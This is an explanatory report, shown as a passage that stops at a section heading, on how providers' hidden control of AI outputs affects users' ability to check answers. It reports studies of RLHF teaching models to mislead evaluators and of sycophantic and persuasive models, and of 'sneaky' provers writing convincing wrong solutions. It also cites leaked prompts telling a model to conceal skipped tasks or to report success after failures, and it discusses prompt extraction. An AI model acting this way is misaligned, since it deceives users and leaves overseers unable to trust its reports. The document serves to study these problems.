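# Whether providers' control of AI outputs makes them harder for users to check

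## What checking an AI answer involves, and where providers can change the answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that writes answers to requests. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Most people send their requests over the internet to a company, which runs the model and sends back an answer. The company can change the answer at several points along the way, often without telling the user. Whether that makes the answer harder to check depends on who is checking and what they want to find out.

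The *provider* is the company that runs a model and serves its answers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a hospital or law firm, that builds on a provider's model or offers it to its own staff or clients. The *user* types the request and reads the answer. Some users deal with the provider directly, while others go through a deployer, which may know little more than they do about what the provider has done.

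Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a hospital's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot says it isn't, because taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. A *correctness check* tests whether what the answer says is true or works, and the patient can do one here by reading the package leaflet or calling a pharmacist. A *completeness check* tests whether the answer leaves out something important or falls short of what the model could have done. If the chatbot doesn't mention that naproxen, a similar painkiller, carries the same danger, the patient may buy naproxen instead, even though everything in the answer is true.

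A *provenance check* establishes which model produced the answer, and under which instructions and interventions. A *repeatability check* tests whether the same request gives the same or an equivalent answer later, which matters to a nurse who wants to rely on the chatbot every day. The patient can get good advice without either check, but the hospital probably needs both to decide whether to keep the chatbot.

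### The path of one request

The provider starts influencing the answer long before the patient types anything. *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model's Responses*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, lists the model's architecture, its training data, feedback from human raters and safety adjustments among the things that determine a response. A provider could, for example, train its model to send people to a doctor whenever they ask about doses. To the patient, this would look like the way the chatbot normally answers, and they would learn at most the model's name.

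When the patient presses enter, the model receives the question along with a *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions that the provider or deployer places before the conversation and that the user usually can't see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of command in which the provider's rules come first, the deployer's next and the user's wishes last. The hospital might add an instruction to discuss only the medicines it stocks, and the answer could omit naproxen for that reason alone. Changing a system prompt takes a text edit and no retraining. The paper also documents that the AI company xAI revised the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times in one week of July 2025. Some providers publish some of their prompts, and outsiders occasionally detect unpublished ones. Models process text in short chunks called tokens, and *AgentProv* (2026)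 describes a scan of token counts that detected hidden system prompts at some of the commercial services tested. Token counts can show that a prompt exists and roughly how long it is, but not what it says.

Next, the question may go through a *classifier*, a separate model that flags requests or answers of a given kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models shows how much can depend on this step. The company offers the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and is available directly only to vetted customers. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests. For example, a crude classifier could flag a patient's question about how much warfarin is too much as an attempt to poison someone. If the provider shows a refusal, the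 patient at least knows that something happened, but the provider can also let the flag change the answer without telling the patient.

*Routing* sends the request to one of several models according to its content or cost. Either the provider or a go-between does this, and the user sees the same chat window whichever model answers. OpenRouter, one of the largest go-betweens, reports more than ten million users and over 500 models, according to *VeriRouter* (2026). The same paper notes that a router can add hidden instructions to a request before forwarding it, or remove something the customer asked for. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, argue that a provider whose customers can't see inside the service can secretly switch to a cheaper model and charge the old price. They present this *model substitution* as a risk that follows from commercial incentives,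 and don't accuse any particular company of it.

The model then writes its answer, and the provider can alter the computation during this step. A model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. A *steering vector* is another list of numbers, which the provider adds to the activations to push the answer in a chosen direction, such as greater caution. This doesn't change the wording of the request or the model's stored weights.

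In *parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT), the provider keeps the model's original weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights on examples of the behaviour it wants. Because the added set is small, the provider can use it for some requests and not others.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the document in which Anthropic named both methods as ways to weaken Claude Fable 5's help with certain AI development work without telling the user. The company apologised for this policy two days later, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

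*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the patient could detect tampering by asking the chatbot about it. The researchers altered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in some cases and had it choose whether or not they had intervened. It reported an intervention in about 36% of the cases where there was one and about 20% of the cases where there was none. This model's answer is therefore weak evidence either way, especially when it reports no intervention, though larger models may do better.

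The finished text then goes through the *output filter*. Orange describes automatic moderation, which can block or alter an answer, and re-ranking, in which the system ranks several candidate answers and puts the preferred one first. The patient sees only that answer, so they won't know if the second-ranked one mentioned naproxen.

Finally, many models write out their working before they answer. Providers often withhold this text, the *chain of thought*, and show a *reasoning summary* instead. Sun and colleagues measured four OpenAI models in 2025 and found between 25 and 46 tokens of hidden reasoning for every token of answer. A short summary has to leave out nearly all of that reasoning, and the provider decides what stays. The patient therefore sees a paragraph of advice and perhaps a few lines about how the model reached it. Whether even the full chain of thought is faithful, meaning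 that it reflects what actually produced the answer, is a separate problem.

### Hard to interpret, shaped, and hidden

Complaints that AI is a "black box" tend to run together three facts that have different causes and different cures.

A model is hard to interpret when nobody, including the provider, can trace why its weights produce one answer rather than another. This is true even of models whose weights anyone can download. Providers shape answers when they deliberately influence them through training, prompts, filters and other means. Every provider does this, and a provider can do so openly, for example by publishing its system prompt. Providers hide their shaping when they choose not to tell users about it. An undisclosed rule that deletes every mention of naproxen would be easy to understand, but users would not know it existed.

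The distinction matters because progress on one of these problems may not help with the others. Publishing a system prompt doesn't make the model interpretable. Orange concedes in its own study of leaked prompts that knowing what a prompt contains doesn't tell anyone how strongly it influences the answers. Better interpretability doesn't stop providers from hiding things, either. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) presents a display that shows users a model's internal activity as they chat, including its level of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The paper's ethics statement warns that a provider could doctor the display, for example by lowering the sycophancy reading so that an answer looks more factual than it is.

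### Three positions

Ready, a software developer with a small travel company, argues that hidden control makes answers harder to check. When Claude gives bad advice about an AI component, Ready can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction affected the answer. Users need to know why an answer failed to decide whether to supply more context, give up, or take the work to another company. Neumann and colleagues add that users learn how to phrase requests by watching how the model responds, so they may mistake behaviour caused by a system prompt for a fixed trait of the model and misjudge what it can do. Sun and colleagues object that users pay for operations they can't observe, verify or dispute.

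The reply is that an answer's origin matters little because the answer can be checked against the world. A user can run a program to see whether it crashes, or compare an answer about warfarin with the leaflet in the box, which is the same whichever model the hospital used and whatever its prompt contained. People have always used information from sources whose motives they couldn't inspect, and they have coped by testing it. On this view, checking where an answer came from is mostly a substitute for checking whether it is correct, and is worth doing when checking correctness would take too much effort.

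Some also argue that provider control can help users check answers, and that safety requires some secrecy. One leaked prompt that Orange examined has Claude 3.7 search the web when a question concerns events after its training data ends, and others encourage models to admit when they are unsure. Both kinds of instruction give the user something to follow up. Neumann and colleagues grant that confidential prompts can make it harder for users to identify and get round safety mechanisms, and Sun and colleagues accept that raw reasoning would help competitors copy a model and help attackers break its safeguards. These are good reasons to keep the contents of a safeguard secret, but much weaker reasons to conceal that it acted on a particular request, because a provider can usually say "a filter changed this answer" without saying how the filter works. Most of the disagreement between this camp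 and Ready's is about whether providers should disclose that a safeguard acted.

### The best case for checking against the world

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, they came from an unreleased internal model. A provenance check can establish little about how they were produced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them and a summary of the model's attempts, and the rest came with neither. Outsiders also can't rerun the model.

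For many of the results this hardly matters. Around 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a proof assistant, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", in which no mathematician can personally verify every result, so most of them take most results on trust. One of OpenAI's papers proves, over 199 pages, that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement of that theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, which human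 experts check. A reader who understands those nine lines and sees the kernel accept the proof needn't trust OpenAI, its model or the 199-page paper.

The reader must still confirm that the formal statement means what was intended. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the author forgot to exclude it. That mistake is harmless, since no proof of a false statement will pass. A statement so weak that proving it means nothing is more dangerous. Reservoir, the index of Lean software, gives the example of someone who asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a blank, hoping to see the blank filled with "true" or "false". A solver can fill it with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the kernel will accept the proof because any statement is equivalent to itself. In *Checking large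 AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) had already asked Lean's users whether the statement is correct and how one knows.

Checking an AI answer can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. Running the code can also be difficult. Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it on a personal computer. The check was instead done on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

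Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but readers can easily take "it comes with Lean code" to mean "a computer has checked it". Lean's kernel will accept the code even though the main theorem has not been checked.

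Three of the papers without Lean code turned out to be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew them within a day over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. An error like this supports checking against the world, because a competent reader could find it in the text, and knowing which model wrote the paper, or under what prompt, would not change whether the sign was wrong.

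Checking each sentence for errors will not reveal the missing naproxen, because none of the sentences is wrong. To notice the omission, the patient needs a full list of the painkillers to avoid, and a patient who has that list has little need of the chatbot. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians can specify in advance exactly what the proof must establish, but nobody has specified what a complete answer about a sore back must contain. Even a pharmacist who notices the omission cannot tell from the text whether the model left naproxen out by mistake, the hospital's prompt excluded it, or a router sent the question to a cheaper model.

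## Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Answers are easiest to check when their mistakes are obvious. Providers commonly train their models on human approval, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. A model could therefore learn to make errors that are harder to spot, even though nobody at the company wants it to.

### How approval becomes a reward

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The developer has a model write two answers to the same request, and a person, the *rater*, picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score, and a standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

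probability = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The main model then writes answers to many more requests. The reward model scores them, because having people read them all would cost too much, and the developer changes the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

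Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that can be confused in this process: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model predicts that the person will think so. RLHF trains the model to do well on the reward model's prediction, and the developer hopes that correctness will follow. Suppose a rater compares two answers to the patient on warfarin. One recommends naproxen and cites a study, while the other says to ask a pharmacist before taking any painkiller. If the rater doesn't know that the combination is dangerous and has no time to look it up, they may well choose the first. Enough choices like this teach the reward model to give high scores to confident citations, including invented ones. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people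 approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or flattering.

Raters can also hold their preferences weakly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. Wu then trained reward models on data with some of the choices reversed at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered the usual accuracy measure by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily overlook the damage. These swaps and reversals were artificial, so they don't show how many real ratings are wrong. AI judges aren't an obvious replacement for people, because the median model in Wu's tests abandoned its stated preference 91% of the time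 under explicit social pressure.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. In the question-answering task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. Each task covered 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

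The researchers used two reward models for question answering. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

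| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers judged correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column gives the false positive rate, which the researchers calculated on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

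After RLHF, the question-answering model produced more plausible false evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model produced tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF, but evaluators found the error in the earlier program because its layout was clearer. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, false positives rose much less.

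In December 2025, however, a failed replication cast doubt on these findings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the published code that the reward models for question answering were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The model in training was given only a short opening piece of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so persuasion is almost the only way to increase its reward.

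Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward and full passages, using the newer Llama 3.1 model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, and the older model or the lack of reasoning probably explains some of the rest. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the training code had cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, but they didn't retrain the model.

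Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since real raters can't check everything either. This is a fair defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, because providers do face questions that their raters can't check. It is a much weaker defence of hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. The paper mentioned neither choice. The experiment is best read as evidence of what RLHF can do when neither the model nor its judge has the facts.

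The experiment doesn't establish that the effect holds in current models, and its percentages shouldn't be applied to them. Its models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, were small even for 2024, and commercial developers now reward many things besides approval. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that products trained on user feedback have already shown the problem.

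### Flattery and persuasion in ChatGPT's models

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that when a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

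OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. Two days after release it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

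OpenAI had used users' approval in both training and testing the model, so the test was poorly suited to revealing flattery. Someone who judges an answer by whether it fits their own opinion has the same problem, because a flattering answer will always pass. OpenAI caught the flattery quickly, but it was blatant and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A milder tendency to agree could last much longer. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat issues such as deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch.

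Reward models usually predict approval, but developers can also build one that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. For some models, the system wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would shift the person's opinion most. With open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and didn't clearly change persuasion.

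The gap between two versions of GPT-4o was larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers treat the two versions as equal in size and attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, which they couldn't inspect. They instructed every model in the study to persuade, so this doesn't show that the newer version was less accurate in ordinary use.

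Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended heavily on how many checkable claims a model made. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a large Llama model told to fabricate information made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so hardly anyone could have looked up 22 claims during one.

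### Rewarding answers that are easy to check

Developers can also train models to make checking easier, but rewarding only correct answers can make it harder, because the model isn't rewarded for being easy to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and rewarded it only for getting school mathematics problems right, not for pleasing or persuading anyone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging them, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

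The researchers' remedy is a game between a strong model, the *prover*, and a much weaker one, the *verifier*, with about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. It runs in rounds:

1. The prover writes correct and incorrect solutions, and the developer uses the known answers to train the verifier to tell them apart.
2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
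3. The developer adds the new solutions to the verifier's training data and starts again, so that old tricks stop working.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for that problem. A solution that scores above average gets a positive reward if it suits the prover's role and a negative reward if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1, whatever the role.

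In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, which were easy to read but more often wrong. The training used no human ratings of clarity, so it is encouraging that writing for a weak model also helped people. The evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

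Training the helpful prover to be legible as well as correct kept only about half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, against 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, but it loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. The pair scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

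Both methods need problems with known answers, and both papers tested only school mathematics. It is unclear how much the benefit would carry over to advice about a sore back, where the correct answers are not all known. Separately, a clear solution may not show how the model reached its answer.

### What the provider controls

This can happen without a secretive provider. Wen and colleagues used open models, and Hackenburg and colleagues made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model's weights and still be misled by its output. Wen and colleagues also describe an unintended harm, unlike a hidden instruction or a deliberate weakening.

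Providers nevertheless choose what to reward, how long raters have, which sources raters can consult, and how much a thumbs-up counts. These choices affect the correctness check, which people who favour checking answers against the world rely on most. They most weaken the checks that a reader improvises after seeing the answer. In the programming experiment, the full set of tests still caught the faulty programs that had passed the evaluators' own few tests. It is much harder for a persuasive model to get a wrong answer past a leaflet or test suite written independently of that answer.

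Secrecy matters more when something has gone wrong. Chandna and colleagues could discover the missing passages because Wen and colleagues had published their code. Users had no comparable way to find the thumbs-up reward, and the public learned about it from OpenAI a week after the release. Even training for legibility can give the provider a model that outsiders might want to know about. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful and sneaky provers are the same model, and an instruction in its prompt determines whether it writes a clear, correct solution or a convincing wrong one.

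## Hidden system prompts

The prover in the last experiment wrote a clear solution or a misleading one depending on an instruction in its prompt. Commercial AI products also follow instructions in their prompts, which users rarely see.

### Who overrules whom

The provider's instructions outrank the deployer's, and the deployer's outrank the user's, so a user can't always get round an instruction by asking. If the hospital's prompt limits the chatbot to medicines in stock, the patient on warfarin could ask for every painkiller to avoid, and a model that follows this ranking would still leave out naproxen if the hospital didn't stock it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that most parties see only the instructions they wrote themselves. The hospital can't read the provider's instructions, and the provider may not know that its model is advising patients.

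Models don't follow this order perfectly. They often struggle with complicated rules, particularly in long conversations, so an instruction may shape the first answer and have little effect on the twentieth.

*Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* (Salvaggio, 2023) uses image generation to show how users can mistake the effect of an instruction for a property of the model. ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before passing them to OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3. If the image model on its own drew every doctor as a white man, the rewriting could add words such as "black" or "woman" so that users saw a varied group of doctors. Users might then conclude that training had removed the bias, even though it would return wherever requests weren't rewritten. Salvaggio accepts that many rewrites were harmless or helpful, but objects that they stop outsiders from finding and measuring a model's real biases.

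A user could separate the effects of the model from those of its system prompt by keeping the model and changing the prompt, but users can change only their own messages. Trying another product may not help, since it may have a hidden prompt too. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that the coding agent Antigravity adds a system prompt that its users neither see nor control. If someone compares two models through two such products, the differences they find may come from the hidden prompts.

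### How much a prompt changes the answers

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, collected 288,000 responses from four commercial models. For each of eight sets of questions they wrote three system prompts: an original, a paraphrase of it, and one that set a different task in the same field. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measured how similar the responses were, and calculated η², the share of the variation that the choice of prompt explains:

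η² = variation between prompts / total variation

The average was 24.4% across seven of the sets. The researchers left out the eighth, on legal contracts, because of a data fault. The figure was 42.9% for school mathematics and only 1.7% for MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge. These percentages measure how different the responses look, not how many are wrong. Mathematics problems also have one right answer, so much of the 42.9% presumably comes from different working that leads to the same answer. A prompt seems able to change an explanation far more than a short factual answer.

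*Position is Power* examines changes in the substance of models' answers. The researchers told six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google who the user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message, and then asked for descriptions of 50 demographic groups. For each group, they measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across the different kinds of user. When the user's identity was stated explicitly, every model except GPT-4o mini had a larger average gap with the information in the system prompt than in the user's message.

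When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When the user's message gave the same identity, the model wrote that centrists "typically occupy the middle ground of the political spectrum". In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases for resources such as organ transplants. Gemini 1.5 Pro put the second and third transplant candidates in a different order depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message identified the user as Black.

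However, the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message didn't, so the experiment can't establish that position alone caused the difference. The models tested also date from 2024. The experiment is still good evidence that a sentence the user can't see can turn a neutral description into a partisan one.

A person who reads a system prompt in full could still easily miss some of its effects, because the wording doesn't mention them. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) compared short descriptions of a character with descriptions of about 200 words. In role-play, models with the longer descriptions were less likely to admit to being AI when asked, even if the prompt didn't cover how to answer that question.

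### What leaked prompts contain

The largest audit of these instructions, *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), relies mostly on leaks. It covers the prompts of 88 commercial products, taken from six public collections on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Companies published some of the prompts in these collections, and users extracted others by getting a model to output them.

A Claude model first marked passages that might protect or harm users in eight areas, including truthfulness, privacy and respect for the user's choices. Six trained annotators screened its suggestions. Three experts then decided the final labels, calling an instruction problematic only if all three agreed. Lin and colleagues say they reviewed 3,249 instructions, while their final dataset has 2,420 labels (2,346 protective and 74 problematic) on 1,818 separate passages.

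Those 74 instructions against users' interests came from 34 of the 88 products (38.6%). Many of them have little to do with checking answers. The most common kind, found in 18.2% of products, concerned users' control and often had a coding tool or agent act without asking for confirmation. Problematic instructions about truthfulness appeared in 13 products (14.8%).

A few of the instructions directly affect users' ability to check outputs. One covers triggers, or automated tasks, that make no sense: "DO NOT execute it and DO NOT tell the user about it." The user may then believe that the task ran. Another has the model "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" when a command doesn't produce the expected output, so the model could report success after a failure. The user can still discover the failure by inspecting the result, but has less reason to look. A third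 has the model work personal information into its responses "without explanation", so two people could get different answers to the same question and not know why.

Almost every product also had protective instructions, such as "NEVER lie or make things up", and the average number per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 29% in the fourth. Anthropic's products did best, averaging 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones. An Anthropic model proposed the passages, which could have biased the results in Anthropic's favour, although people made the final decisions.

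The sample can't support a claim about AI products in general, because it probably over-represents technically skilled users and products with weak protection against extraction, and some of the prompts may be out of date. Lin and colleagues found another copy of the same product's prompt for 50 of the 88, but only 22 of the 50 overlapped with the other copy by more than 70%. Companies revise their prompts often, which explains some of the mismatch.

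The audit also covers the instructions companies wrote rather than how the models behaved. The coders skipped instructions that define a product's basic function because they regarded them as design choices. So they might have skipped the hospital's rule about stocked medicines, even though that rule would cause the omission that endangers the patient.

### Grok's changing instructions

xAI has been more open about its prompts than most companies, and its chatbot Grok shows both what publication can achieve and where it falls short. In February 2025 a change to Grok's system prompt briefly suppressed answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. In May, after another change, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed unauthorised changes by an employee both times, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit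 that assesses AI companies' safety practices. After the May incident the company put Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised to keep them up to date.

Users caught the May change because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it. They would have found it much harder to spot an instruction that affected only answers to questions about South Africa.

In July Grok produced antisemitic answers, and xAI again blamed the prompt, quoting a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line doesn't appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to automate this.

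Even the published changes were hard to keep up with. Neumann and colleagues record that on 9 July xAI deleted a line permitting politically incorrect claims, on 12 July it added a similar one, and on 15 July it told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. Anyone who tested Grok's politics at the start of that week would have had to test it again by the end of it.

### The undocumented instructions in GPT-5

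Deployers can also be unaware of hidden system prompts. Many of them use a model through the provider's API, a connection that lets their own software send requests, and write their own system prompts for it. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave the correct date when asked through OpenAI's API on 15 August 2025. A model can't learn today's date from its training, so OpenAI must have been supplying it. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, GPT-5 gave the date in French, so his prompt had been added to the hidden one without replacing it.

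Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be the rest, which set the default length and detail of answers to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about the setting by name, GPT-5's answer was about 3 out of 10. This gives the extracted text some support, though a model's account of its own instructions isn't reliable.

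The date is harmless, but a default of brevity could cause harm. If the hospital used such a model, the instruction could lead it to omit the sentence about naproxen, and the hospital's staff would not find the cause in their own prompt. The extracted text lets developers and users override the default by asking for more detail, but they are more likely to do so if they know the default exists.

### What providers publish

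In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven companies disclosed:

| Company | System prompts published | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's website and mobile apps, since August 2024, with changes logged | Nothing for the API; some tool descriptions missing |
| xAI | Grok, since May 2025 | Copied by hand, with at least one line missing |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | None for their leading systems | Everything |
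| Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI | None for the services they host | Users who run the downloadable models can set their own prompt |

Individual companies may have changed their practice since then, but in 2026 Lin et al. and Neumann et al. both still described disclosure as the exception.

Users can read Anthropic's log to learn whether an odd refusal follows from a written rule, or whether a rule changed between two dates, but they can't confirm that the published text is complete. For example, Lin and colleagues report that two leaked copies of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 differ in length, at about 102,000 and 237,000 characters, because only one includes the full definitions of the model's tools. These definitions describe what the model can do and how, so they can affect answers as much as the main text does.

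Users also cannot confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. Asking the model is a poor test, because many prompts instruct it not to answer. Microsoft suggested that its customers tell the model to decline such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent". People who collect leaked prompts repeat the extraction in separate chats to rule out invention, but consistent answers can still come from a source other than the hidden prompt. When an anonymous customer reported that Grok 4 Heavy was hiding its prompt, Willison first thought this was deliberate and later thought it might be a display fault. Another customer obtained text that might have been the ordinary Grok prompt, which the model could have found by searching the web.

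Chen and colleagues designed their method to detect stolen prompts, but a user could in principle use it to check a provider, by running the published prompt through the API and comparing the answers with those from the chat product. The result would be weak evidence. On one set of short answers, adding one sentence asking for a formal tone cut the method's score from 0.978 to 0.547, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A harmless addition could therefore look like a different prompt. The user would also miss a hidden rule about one medicine unless they happened to ask about that medicine. In addition, the API may add its own instructions, as it did with GPT-5.

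### The case for secrecy, and review in confidence

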